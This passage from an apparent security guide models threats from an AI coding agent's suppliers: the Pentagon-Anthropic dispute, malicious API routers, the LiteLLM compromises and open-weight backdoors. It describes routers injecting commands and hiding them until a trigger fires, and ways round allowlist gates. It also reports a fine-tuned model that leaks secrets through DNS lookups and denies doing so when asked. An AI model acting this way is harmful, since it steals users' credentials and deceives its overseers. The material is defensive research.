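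**Legal compulsion.** In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, because the New York Times and other publishers wanted it as evidence in their copyright lawsuits. OpenAI normally removed deleted conversations within 30 days. It fought the order and lost, and had to keep new data until late September. The order also covered data from business customers who used OpenAI's models through its API, except those whose agreements said that OpenAI stored nothing. For a shop without such an agreement, a customer's address from an error log could have stayed on OpenAI's servers long after the promised deletion date, even though OpenAI wanted to delete it. An agreement that the provider will never store the data is therefore stronger protection than a promise to delete it.

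**Business or policy decisions.** In June 2025, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models, which Windsurf had been buying for its coding harness. Windsurf's chief executive said the company had received less than five days' notice. News outlets had reported that OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, was about to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. The purchase fell through, another company bought Windsurf, and the Claude models returned to Windsurf.

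Windsurf's users had no dispute with Anthropic, and many had probably never dealt with it directly. Some could continue by supplying their own Anthropic keys. A supplier to the shop's harness vendor can therefore also be a point of control, even if the shop has no contract with that supplier.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute over whether Anthropic might disable its own model became the largest public test of how to classify a provider. The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 it used Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security customers, on partner companies' platforms. Anthropic's terms allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

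In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree, or he would designate it a supply chain risk or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused.

On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) reports that he allowed six months for a handover to another provider. Some agencies cut off their staff's access within hours or days. Those users lost the model because of their own government's decision, while Anthropic was still willing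 to serve them.

The formal designation followed on 3 March under two laws. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, gave the rationale in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that the company could "attempt to disable" the model or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He said the Pentagon would be operating a "black box controlled by a hostile party".

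This fear became more concrete when an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Media reports in the court record connected the question to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Michael wrote that the question raised doubts about whether Anthropic "would cause their software to stop working". Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company didn't object to Claude's use in the operation.

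Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts because each law has its own route for review. The courts disagreed at both the preliminary and the final stage.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court, California | Older procurement law (section 3252) | Designation suspended |
| 8 April | Appeals court, Washington, D.C. | 2018 supply-chain law (section 4713) | Designation stays in force during the case |
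| 27 August | District court, California | Older procurement law | Designation unlawful |
| 25 September | Appeals court, Washington, D.C. | 2018 supply-chain law | Designation upheld, two judges to one |

In April, the appeals court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Axios' *Anthropic* reports that the preliminary rulings together left Anthropic out of new Pentagon contracts but free to work with other agencies.

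Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner*, filed on 22 April 2026, responds to the fear of a shutdown by stating that the company has "no back door or remote kill switch" for a model inside a secure government system. Anthropic's staff can't log in to change or stop the model, and the model doesn't change by itself. The company can influence how Claude operates there only before the Pentagon puts a version into use, and the government tests each version first.

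The government's argument then changed. On 17 March, Michael had called it reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In the next declaration, a week later, Michael discussed only the risk in new versions of the model. By the summer, the government's lawyers in California were saying that the Pentagon's true concern was that Anthropic would supply a "poisoned" update, not that it had real-time access.

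Lin rejected this theory too. The government had conceded in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. That left only the government's distrust of Anthropic, which rested largely on the company's public criticism and its questions about how the military used Claude. Lin also found that the government had retaliated against protected speech and denied Anthropic a fair hearing beforehand.

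The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* quotes Michael saying Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk". This was true of the designation under the 2018 law, because Lin had no power to review it.

On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Hegseth wrote on X, "Confirmed: @AnthropicAI = Supply Chain Risk" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026), and a Pentagon spokesman said the ruling completely validated the department's position. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, considered a rehearing likely, but the court had not decided by 20 November.

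The dispute also affects coding agents. The law firm A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* explains that, by the government's account, the older law did not stop a contractor from using Claude Code under a general licence to write software for a national-security system. The 2018 law might prohibit such use. Contractors whose contracts contain the relevant clause must look for it, report it within three business days and submit a risk-reduction plan within ten.

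### Two laws and the two parts of the test

The older law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin therefore had to ask the test's second question, whether there was reason to expect Anthropic to seek the harm, and she found no such reason.

The 2018 law's definition doesn't mention an adversary. It lists acts such as sabotage and maliciously introducing unwanted functions, and ends with "or otherwise manipulate". CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority read "manipulate" as to skilfully arrange, operate or control, and "deny" a function as to decline to allow it. Neither requires a bad motive. In the court's words, the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". This reading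 is close to the first question of the test.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In light of the surrounding words, she read "manipulate" as covering only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. On her reading, the law doesn't cover a contractor that openly enforces limits the government dislikes. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the Secretary's demands and risking designation.

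The Pentagon's best argument is that Anthropic trains the next version of a model even if it can't change the deployed one, and the majority wrote that the military can't use AI systems "trapped in amber". Testing each version helps less than Anthropic suggests, because a tester who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger probably won't find the backdoor. The majority also accepted that a clean break was better than a slow inquiry into every contractor's use of Claude. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that two judges at the May hearing suggested that unpredictable models and a lack of trust in the vendor might be reason enough.

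Anthropic replies that a real saboteur would have signed the Pentagon's terms and quietly subverted its systems. This is good evidence against a secret plan, but it has no bearing on open withdrawal, which the Pentagon also worried about and which Anthropic's two restrictions made more likely.

The Pentagon's conduct is stronger evidence for Anthropic. The day after the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. The military also planned to keep using Claude for up to six months, and the government later discussed Anthropic's new model, Mythos, with the company. An organisation that expected sabotage would hardly have done any of this. Lin saw a similar contradiction in Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated the company as essential. But being essential is consistent with being a point of control, and it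 is what makes a supplier's refusal dangerous.

The record therefore supports calling Anthropic a point of control for the Pentagon, mainly through its next models, but gives little support for calling it an adversary. The problem with the appeals ruling is that it allows the government to exclude a company from the military's entire supply chain, and to attach a label associated with spies and saboteurs, without having to find it hostile. Nobody disputed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. Anthropic's brief listed several narrower measures, such as not renewing contracts, setting conditions for particular missions, or restricting only the systems that might involve autonomous weapons or surveillance.

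Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the petition's complaint that the ruling gives officials "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive. Anthropic has an interest in that argument, but the problem is real for threat modelling too. Almost every important supplier passes the first part of the test, so a rule that punishes suppliers for passing it can't help anyone choose between them.

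### How hosting changes the answer

Little evidence supported the fear that Anthropic could switch off Claude Gov. The shop would have good reason to fear a shutoff, because its requests go to the provider's own servers.

| Can the provider... | When it hosts the model, as for the shop | When the model runs inside a government system |
|---|---|---|
| Read the prompts? | Yes | No |
| Block a request as it arrives? | Yes | No, but the model may refuse because of its training |
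| Change the model in use? | Yes, at any time | No, it can only offer a new version |
| Stop the service? | Yes, by closing the account | No, but it can withhold the next version |
| Hide a harmful behaviour in the model? | Yes | Yes, before delivery |

The right-hand column relies mainly on a declaration by Anthropic's head of public-sector business, which the government did not rebut in California. In the appeals court, Michael filed a further declaration describing ways Anthropic could affect a model after delivery. Anthropic answered that its engineers would have access to a deployed model only if the Pentagon granted it, and that they would work under the Pentagon's supervision.

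Similar safeguards can give a provider very different powers. Commercial Claude's monitoring can intervene in real time. Claude Gov's monitoring gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the software can't block anything. The usage policy that started the dispute was a contractual promise that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing on the Pentagon's systems.

Moving a model to new servers also moves control to whoever runs them. In the Pentagon's case, that could be a cloud company or a contractor, which might be able to stop the model or read the prompts. If the shop bought the same model through its cloud company, the provider might no longer be able to close the shop's account by itself, but the cloud company could stop both the agent and the database. Running a model on the shop's own machines would remove some of these powers, but it has drawbacks,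 which are discussed in a later section.

### What each label requires

A point of control calls mainly for preparation, while an adversary also calls for distrust of everything it supplies.

| Concern | If the party is a point of control | If it is also an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| The service stops | A second supplier and a manual procedure, both tested | The same, planned for the worst possible moment |
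| The product changes | Notice in the contract and fixed versions | Verification of every update, since a hostile party won't give honest notice |
| The party sees data | Only what the task needs, with agreed limits on storage | No secrets at all |
| The party influences commands | Narrow keys, logs and backups | The same, and a check that the party neither supplied nor can alter |
| The shop leaves | A handover period and a copy of its settings and records | Withdrawal of all access first, then the move |

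In the model provider's case, the shop can prepare most of this in a few days. It can keep its instruction file and test tasks in a form that works with another model, and write down how to widen a column by hand. It can also ask for a contract term that requires notice of changes, although a small customer may have to accept standard terms. Windsurf's experience suggests planning for less than a week's notice. The Pentagon allowed 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from its systems, so a large organisation may need far more time than its supplier gives it.

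To limit the vendor's control, the shop can pin the harness to one version and test each update on a machine without the cloud key. It should also check whether the update changed any default that affects approvals.

The shop can't follow the right-hand column completely while it uses a hosted model, because the model has to read the material it works on. The shop can still keep keys and addresses out of that material. If it expected its provider to attack it, it would usually be sensible to stop using that provider.

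The earlier rule about takeovers, to plan for malice if the damage would be permanent, still applies when a vendor or provider is labelled a point of control rather than an adversary. Amazon was not its customers' adversary in July 2025, but its official update carried an instruction to destroy their data. The defences against both the vendor and the provider should therefore include the right-hand column's protection against deletion of the orders, starting with a key that can't delete anything. The middle column is enough for a price rise or a retired model.

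### Evidence that should change the label

Concealment is the strongest reason to reclassify a supplier as an adversary. The shop should do so if it finds access the supplier had denied having, data the supplier took outside the contract, or a deliberate change the supplier hid. Another reason is that the supplier clearly profits from the particular harm, as with model substitution. A new owner, or a new law that lets someone compel the supplier, changes who might be acting through it, so the shop should answer the takeover question again.

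Public criticism, hard bargaining and refusals under a published policy are weak evidence that a vendor is hostile, but they can be good evidence that its service may stop. When Anthropic said openly which uses it would not permit, the Pentagon learned, before an operation depended on the answer, that it might need another supplier for those uses. A customer who treats such a statement as sabotage gives the next supplier a reason to keep quiet about its limits.

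An error doesn't make a supplier hostile, but its response gives customers some evidence of whether it is acting in good faith. Reporting the fault promptly, explaining it and helping customers recover suggests that it is, while denying the fault until outsiders prove it suggests otherwise, even if the original fault was innocent.

A party stops being a point of control as soon as the shop removes its access, whether or not the shop trusts it. Establishing that a supplier isn't hostile takes longer. Good behaviour is only partial evidence, because an adversary waiting for a better opportunity would also behave well.

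A private operator doesn't need to prove any of this to a court and can drop a supplier over a bad feeling. It should still write down the evidence for the label it gives the supplier, because the label determines what it spends on checks and whether it has to replace a working product.

### Whether the milder label breeds complacency

A security team might object that staff will read "point of control, not an adversary" as "safe", then go without a backup provider and install every update on the day it arrives. On this view, calling every supplier hostile would at least keep people alert.

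The objection has some force, since developers who approve nearly every prompt are unlikely to become careful because of a phrase in a threat model. But calling a vendor hostile doesn't guarantee action either. The Pentagon declared Anthropic an unacceptable threat and still planned to use its model for months because it had no immediate replacement. A tested second supplier would have reduced that dependence more than the label did.

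If the team labels the shop's vendor, router company, provider and cloud company all as hostile, it also can't tell from the label which of them needs an independent check this week and which needs only a better contract. The team will probably end up ignoring the label, because it has to work with all four every day.

The better protection against complacency is to attach dated tasks to the "point of control" label and make one person responsible for them. Once a quarter, the shop could block the provider's address for an afternoon and ask a developer to repair a test checkout without the provider's help. If the repair fails, the shop isn't ready for an outage.

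## When should the route to the model, or the model's origin, be treated as hostile?

An outage test can't expose a router that changes commands or a model with a hidden harmful behavior from its training, because with either one the service keeps running and the checkout usually gets repaired. The shop therefore has little evidence from its own use when deciding whether to label either one hostile.

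### Why a router can read and change everything

When the shop signed up with the router company, somebody entered the router's address in the harness's settings, so the harness opens its encrypted connection to the router instead of the model provider (step 3). The router decrypts the request, chooses a provider, and forwards the request over a second encrypted connection. The response comes back the same way (step 5). *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), which proposes running routers on attested hardware, notes that the whole conversation exists inside the router in readable form while it handles a request. Encryption stops outsiders from reading the traffic on either connection, but not the router, because it is a legitimate endpoint of both.

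The harness also can't detect whether the response was changed in transit. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides a response into the text a developer reads and the fields the harness acts on, such as a tool's name and arguments. A router can keep the model's explanation about widening a column but pair it with a command that deletes the column. Luo and colleagues found that providers don't sign these fields, and that Claude Code, Cursor, Cline and Continue act on them without checking their origin.

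Providers can do this kind of check. LiteLLM, an open-source router that many companies run on their own servers, reported in February 2026 that OpenAI was rejecting encrypted records of a model's reasoning when the router returned them under a different organisation's key. But the provider is checking its own material in this case, and the harness has no equivalent check for commands.

Luo and colleagues built one. In their design, the provider signs a short record of each exchange:

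$$b = \langle s,\ t,\ H(\kappa(q)),\ H(\kappa(c)) \rangle$$

*s* and *t* identify the session and the turn, *q* is the request and *c* is the command. The function *κ* keeps only the parts that determine what will run, so that harmless reformatting by the router doesn't invalidate the signature, and *H* turns the result into a short fingerprint. A small program beside the harness recomputes the record and withholds any command that doesn't match. In tests it rejected every altered response and no legitimate ones, and added 0.0167% to the response time. The shop can't adopt the design alone, because the provider has to do the signing. A signature also wouldn't show that the model's command was good, or stop the router from copying customers' addresses. The design uses a separate layer of encryption to prevent that copying.

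### What 428 routers did

*Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how routers behave. The researchers paid for access to 28 routers, which they found on the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and in online shops that run on Shopify. They also tested 400 free routers that people had shared in public communities. According to Crosley's summary of the full paper (*Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, 2026), they opened an account with each router, ran a coding agent through it in a sandbox, executed every command that came back, and watched for unexpected connections and file changes. They also sent fake secrets through the routers, including keys for Amazon's cloud (AWS) that raised an alarm when anybody used them.

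| What the router did | Paid (28) | Free (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced a command or software package with the attacker's own | 1 | 8 |
| Hid this behaviour until a condition was met | 0 | 2 |
| Led to use of a planted AWS key | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet | 0 | 1 |

One of the two routers that hid their behaviour waited for 50 requests before it injected anything. The other acted only when the agent was running commands without approval on a Rust or Go project. A company that tested either router for an afternoon would probably have found nothing wrong.

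Liu and colleagues sampled the cheap end of the market and left out enterprise services. Most of the routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and most of the free ones were based on two open-source templates. The rates therefore don't apply to the shop's router company if it is an established business with a contract. Even for paid resellers, the rate is imprecise because one bad router in 28 is consistent with a true rate from about 0.1% to 18%. The count of stolen keys is a minimum because a router that copies a key but never uses it goes undetected.

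Liu and colleagues also showed how an honest router can expose its customers. They leaked an OpenAI key in forums and chat groups that router operators use. Other people used the key to process 100 million tokens (the word fragments that providers bill for), and the researchers could see traffic from more than seven Codex sessions. They also set up badly secured relays on 20 domains and 20 IP addresses. Strangers routed about 2 billion tokens through these decoys, exposing 99 credentials across 440 Codex sessions. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was already running commands without approval, so whoever controlled the relay could have run commands on the users' machines.

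Those users had probably never heard of the relay. Routers buy from one another. Crosley gives the paper's example of a reseller who buys from an aggregator, which reaches the model's host through a second router. The customer configures only the reseller. The shop's router company could be honest and still send the shop's requests through a dishonest supplier, to save money or because its usual supplier was down.

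### Checks on the shop's side

Liu and colleagues tested three defences that a customer can install without a provider's help, using attacks that they generated themselves:

| Defence | Plain injection | Swapped software package | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate that blocks downloads and installations from outside an approved list | 100% blocked | 100% blocked | 1.0% |
| Screening for unusual commands | 89.0% flagged | 50.0% flagged | 6.7% |
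| Permanent log of requests and responses | Recorded only | Recorded only | None |

The gate appears to work very well against attackers who don't know about it, but every attack got through when the researchers placed the harmful file on an approved site or had an innocent-looking command start a script already on the machine. The shop would almost certainly approve GitHub, where anyone can publish a file. A gate of this kind also doesn't check database commands, so it would allow one that removed the delivery-notes column.

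Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, went further and tested what coding agents do with an altered response. They wrote 400 malicious tool calls, 100 each for running harmful code, introducing bugs, stealing private data and installing corrupted packages. In each run, their test router replayed a recorded session on one of three real bug-fixing tasks and altered one response, for a total of 1,200 runs per configuration. They tested four levels of subtlety. At the first, the router replaced the whole response with the malicious call. At the second, it appended the call to a genuine response. At the third, a model also rewrote the explanation to match. At the fourth, the router regenerated the response word by word, leaving no break between the genuine and added parts.

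Fu and colleagues found that Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode blocked none of the malicious calls at any level, even in stricter permission modes. They tested Claude Code in four modes (planning, accepting file edits, auto and skipping permissions), Codex in Auto, Cursor in Auto-review and OpenCode in Plan.

Claude Code's planning mode tells the model not to change anything, but this doesn't stop a hostile router, which can write its own command without the model's cooperation. The modes with an automatic reviewer send their questions to a model through the same router, which can alter the answers. Auto mode blocked 89% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, but the shop can't rely on that figure if the check passes through a router it doesn't trust.

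The zeros need careful interpretation. Fu and colleagues left out Claude Code's default of asking a person, to measure automatic behaviour. The models behind the harnesses came from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, so the study doesn't measure Anthropic's own classifier on a clean connection. They ran each combination of task and attack once. A developer who reads every prompt might well notice a strange command, though the testers in Anthropic's experiment caught fewer than one in seven.

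Fu and colleagues then added two defences to Claude Code running with permissions skipped: a list of approved domains and packages, and a second model, connected directly to its provider, that reviewed each call.

| Level of subtlety | Stopped by the approved list | Stopped by the reviewing model (range over four models) |
|---|---|---|
| Response replaced | 34.9% | 49.9–64.4% |
| Call added | 44.1% | 40.3–51.1% |
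| Explanation rewritten to match | 31.1% | 41.5–51.8% |
| Response regenerated | 30.8% | 39.1–50.8% |

The list did much worse than Liu and colleagues' gate, presumably because many of the 400 calls involved no download. A bug written straight into a file gives the list no domain or package to check. Harmless calls made up 30% to 44% of those the list blocked and 9% to 53% of those the reviewing models blocked. The reviewing models never inspected calls that edited existing files.

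Running the tests afterwards isn't a safe substitute, because ordinary tests check whether the code works, and the attacker wants it to work too. Luo and colleagues used a router to insert security holes into bug fixes for Django, a web framework, in 60 runs where the fix left room for one. The code failed a hidden security check in 69% of the runs, while about half the altered fixes passed their public tests. On a larger set of short programming problems, 99.7% of the altered solutions that passed their tests had the weakness.

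Narrow permissions on the cloud key still protect the orders database, but not the shop's source code. A reviewer with its own connection to a provider is worth having to protect the code, even if it stops only half of the attacks.

### LiteLLM: an honest router taken over

In March 2026, criminals got into LiteLLM's supply chain. LiteLLM's developers had no motive to harm its users, so the takeover is the only reason to treat LiteLLM as hostile in this case.

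Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, explain how they think LiteLLM was compromised. Its build system ran Trivy, a security scanner, without fixing which version to use. Attackers had already compromised Trivy. All the build steps shared one environment, which held the long-lived passwords for publishing LiteLLM, so the corrupted scanner could read them. On 24 March the attackers used the passwords to upload their own versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI, the public library of Python packages.

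LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the malicious packages were online for about 40 minutes. They collected cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets from the machines they ran on, and sent them to an address resembling LiteLLM's own. Users of the official Docker image, a ready-made copy of the program, were not affected because it specified exact versions of its parts. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* attributes the incident to dependency confusion, in which a build system fetches an attacker's package because of its name. But LiteLLM's account, which comes from the people who investigated the incident, attributes it to stolen publishing passwords.

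Part of the harmful code was in the file that runs the router, so the attackers could in principle have rewritten commands as well as stolen secrets. LiteLLM reports only the theft.

LiteLLM then improved its build system and began to sign its Docker images so that customers could check where an image came from, but it was compromised again in October by a different route. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that in May the company had accidentally published the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. Somebody deleted the file, but nobody cancelled the key. In October an attacker used it to get at LiteLLM's code on GitHub, with three stolen access tokens according to Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*. On 21 October, LiteLLM's own pipeline "built, signed and published"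 a malicious version, so checking the signature would not have revealed the attack.

Martin cites the security company Wiz, which counted about 49,000 downloads. Automated systems download packages repeatedly, so the number of victims is probably lower. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen AWS keys to see which AI models they gave access to. Stolen access to models is easy to resell, as Liu and colleagues' leaked key showed, and some of it may well end up behind a cheap router.

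Waiting two weeks before installing updates would have kept the shop from installing either bad release, but not every fix can wait that long. Crosley describes a flaw, fixed in August, that let any logged-in user of a LiteLLM router make it send the company's provider keys to an address the user chose. If the shop ran its own router, it would no longer rely on the router company, but someone at the shop would have to read these announcements.

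Routers also do damage by accident. For six days in July, two LiteLLM versions moved some of Claude Code's instructions to a different part of the request on one route through Amazon. Answers stayed correct, but the provider could no longer reuse its earlier work. Customers' daily spending doubled or tripled, and they learned of the problem from the bill.

### Models whose training nobody can check

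An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can download. The shop could run one itself or pay a provider to run it, but either way somebody has to decide whether to trust the file containing the weights.

Model files in some older formats could run a program as soon as a user loaded them, and security researchers have found malicious ones on public download sites. Newer formats such as safetensors solve that problem by containing only numbers, but those numbers can still encode harmful behaviour.

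*Model-as-a-Trojan* (Haryati and Zychlinski, October 2026), by two researchers at the security company JFrog, demonstrated this with Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. The researchers fine-tuned it to steal a secret in the first turn of any conversation where it could run shell commands. The model read the secret from its environment, sent it out hidden in DNS lookups, and then answered the user as normal. The training took about three hours on a laptop-class computer.

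The theft worked from inside a sandbox that blocked all traffic except DNS lookups, which most sandboxes allow. The model carried it out in all 20 trials where its instructions forbade the behaviour. When asked about it directly in ten trials, the model disclosed nothing. Without shell access it behaved like any other assistant, so someone who tested it in a chat window would have approved it.

The demonstration depends on three conditions that an operator controls: the harness runs the first command without asking, a secret is within reach, and name lookups can reach the public internet. The shop currently meets the first two and very likely the third. Restricting lookups to approved names stopped the theft, and the refused lookups revealed the attempt. A fake key in the sandbox would also have helped to reveal it.

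Haryati and Zychlinski describe similar work by others. One group trained agents that behaved properly until a chosen year and then stole credentials in at least 99.6% of the requests that met the condition. Standard safety benchmarks did not detect this, but monitoring the agent's actions did. Another team spent less than $50 on a model that made the Codex harness upload secret files when a certain phrase appeared. *Malice in Agentland*, an academic study, shows that an attacker can plant such behaviour at three points: in the data used for further training, in the base model before anyone adapts it, or in the environment where the agent collects its training examples. A company that carefully trains its own agent on a downloaded model could therefore inherit malicious behaviour.

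Government testing has mostly measured how easily outsiders can steer these models. In September 2025, the AI testing centre at NIST reported that agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were given. That model is now old, and its successors may do better or worse. The result is a reason to limit what such an agent can reach, but it is not evidence that anyone trained the model to do harm, because a weak model can fail in the same way as a sabotaged one.

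### What has happened and what could

| Threat | Shown in experiments | Seen in real use |
|---|---|---|
| Router rewrites a command | Yes, against all the main harnesses | Yes, by 9 of 428 low-cost routers |
| Router or a later relay steals keys | Yes | Yes, after contact with 17 free routers |
| Attackers take over an honest router's software | Not needed | Yes, LiteLLM in March and October |
| Model file runs a program when loaded | Yes | Yes, on public download sites |
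| Model has theft trained into its weights | Yes, cheaply | All the examples that Haryati and Zychlinski review are researchers' own |

The last row is only partly reassuring, because nobody can search a model's weights for hidden behaviour the way a scanner searches a file for known malware, so a real case could go unnoticed for a long time. But criminals have easier methods. Both attacks on LiteLLM used stolen credentials, a method that reaches many victims at once and doesn't depend on anyone choosing a particular model. For a small shop, I would prioritise securing the router and its updates well above guarding against sabotaged weights.

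### A rule for changing the label

The previous section made concealment the strongest reason to call a supplier an adversary. With routers and model files, waiting for proof of concealment is risky, because the customer can't see copying and may never meet the trigger. The rule therefore has to allow for suspicion on other grounds. The shop should treat a router, a model file or a provider as hostile if any of these is true:

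1. **There is evidence of harm.** A planted key gets used, the provider's records show a different command from the one that arrived, or the supplier hid something it was doing.
2. **Nobody would answer for it.** The shop can't name the company or person behind it, or can't find out who handles the requests next.
3. **Someone else controls it now.** The installed version is one that attackers released, or a stolen key still works.

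If none applies, the party remains a point of control, and the shop still plans for malice where the damage would be permanent.

The second condition treats anonymous operators as hostile because exposure hardly deters someone who can open again under a new name the next day. It holds even though most of the free routers in Liu and colleagues' sample did nothing malicious that the researchers could detect. The condition applies equally to models. A copy of Qwen modified by someone anonymous should be treated as hostile, but Alibaba's original need not be, provided that the shop checks the file's fingerprint against the one Alibaba publishes. A match shows only that the file is the one Alibaba released.

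If the shop has no need for several models, it can connect the harness straight to the provider and avoid the question for routers altogether. Otherwise, the rule gives these labels:

| At the shop | Label | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Router company with a contract and a list of its suppliers | Point of control | Plant a fake key, keep a log outside the router's reach, and turn off automatic acceptance |
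| The same company, if it won't say where requests go next | Adversary | Connect directly to the provider |
| The same company, after someone uses the fake key | Adversary until explained | Disconnect, and replace every key that passed through it |
| The shop's own LiteLLM router, on a version checked and two weeks old | Point of control | Watch for urgent fixes |
| The same router, on version 1.107.0 | Hostile software from a company that isn't | Rebuild the machine and replace its keys |
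| Model file from a known laboratory | Point of control | Test it with a shell and fake secrets, and restrict name lookups |
| Modified model from an unknown account | Adversary | Don't connect it to a shell or a real key |
| Established model provider | Point of control, and covert where a cheaper model would pay | Compare its answers with the genuine model's from time to time |

If someone uses a fake key, the router company may have taken it, but so may a later relay, the model provider or malware on the shop's own machine. To narrow down the source, the shop can send a different fake key by each route and see which one gets used. It should disconnect the router before investigating, because a few days without it would do little harm compared with another week of exposed traffic.

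Restoring the milder label should take longer than removing it. After an incident like LiteLLM's, the shop can reasonably restore it once the supplier has explained the cause and cancelled the stolen keys, and its clean version has been out for a couple of weeks. LiteLLM had done much of that after March, but a key that leaked in May let the next attacker in.

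## How do you decide which layers must be trusted?

Suppose the shop drops its router company and connects the harness directly to the model provider. It then has one fewer supplier that could delete the orders. To find out which remaining layers could still delete them, the shop has to work out its trusted computing base.

### What belongs in a trusted computing base

The term comes from research on shared computers. A 1979 report republished by MITRE (2024), a non-profit that does research for the US government, defines it as all of an operating system's access control mechanisms. In 1983 the Orange Book, the US Defense Department's criteria for evaluating secure computers, widened this to all the hardware, firmware and software that together enforce a security policy. Under these criteria, enforcement also depends on administrators entering the right settings.

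*Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) gives a definition that is easier to apply. It distinguishes a small amount of software and hardware "that security depends on" from a much larger amount that can misbehave without affecting security. This definition fits the test already applied to the router, which was whether a property survives the worst the router could do.

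Lampson and colleagues then qualify their definition. A component outside the trusted computing base can still do harm, but only by making the system refuse something it should have allowed. They call such a system "fail-secure". If the shop's harness were outside the trusted set for deletions, a broken harness could leave the checkout unrepaired but couldn't cause any of the shop's orders to be deleted.

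Aegis OS (Hui Zhao, 2026) runs each coding agent on a copy of the project, and changes reach the original only through a final gate, usually a person's approval. To save time, it skips files whose size and modification date haven't changed when it looks for changes to copy. An agent could hide an edit by faking both, but Aegis OS would then never copy that edit to the original.

Other software fails in the unsafe direction. Apache Magpie's command guard lets a command through if the guard itself has an error. Magpie's tool for running a fixed list of approved operations refuses if it has an error. Anyone who relies on the guard therefore also relies on it to run without errors.

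As the router example showed, each property has its own trusted set. *Requirements and Technology for Computer Security* describes a system as secure only relative to somebody's stated needs, just as an action can be legal in Britain and illegal in the US. In the slides *Security in Distributed Systems*, Lampson (2005) gives the example of a policy that allows only outgoing web access, for which the trusted computing base includes the firewall. Lampson also counts configuration as part of the trusted computing base, so one wrong setting can matter as much as a bug.

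Dehghantanha and Homayoun instead give a single list for a whole system. That makes a good checklist, but the shop couldn't learn from it that the company storing its backups matters for privacy only if the backups are unencrypted, and doesn't matter for deletions from the live database.

### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. James Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, set out an expert panel's plan for making this safe. (This is a different Anderson from the author of *Security Engineering*.) Its central idea is the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that user may do. The mechanism that does the checking must meet three requirements:

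- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It always runs.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The panel reasoned that, because the check must always run, any program exempt from it becomes part of the security apparatus and must also be tamper-proof and small enough to examine.

GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell computer, failed on this point. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but most of the operating system ran without that restriction. Treating the operating system itself as the check would not have solved the problem, because it was 200,000 to 300,000 instructions long, too many for anyone to examine completely, and several teams had already broken into the system.

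The shop can use the same requirements to decide which of its possible checks belong in its trusted set. The broker in the last row is a service that runs on a separate machine, holds the cloud key, and needs a person's approval before it deletes anything.

| Check | Tamper-proof? | Always runs? | Small enough to examine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness's permission prompt | No, the vendor can change it with an update | No, a developer can turn on automatic acceptance | No |
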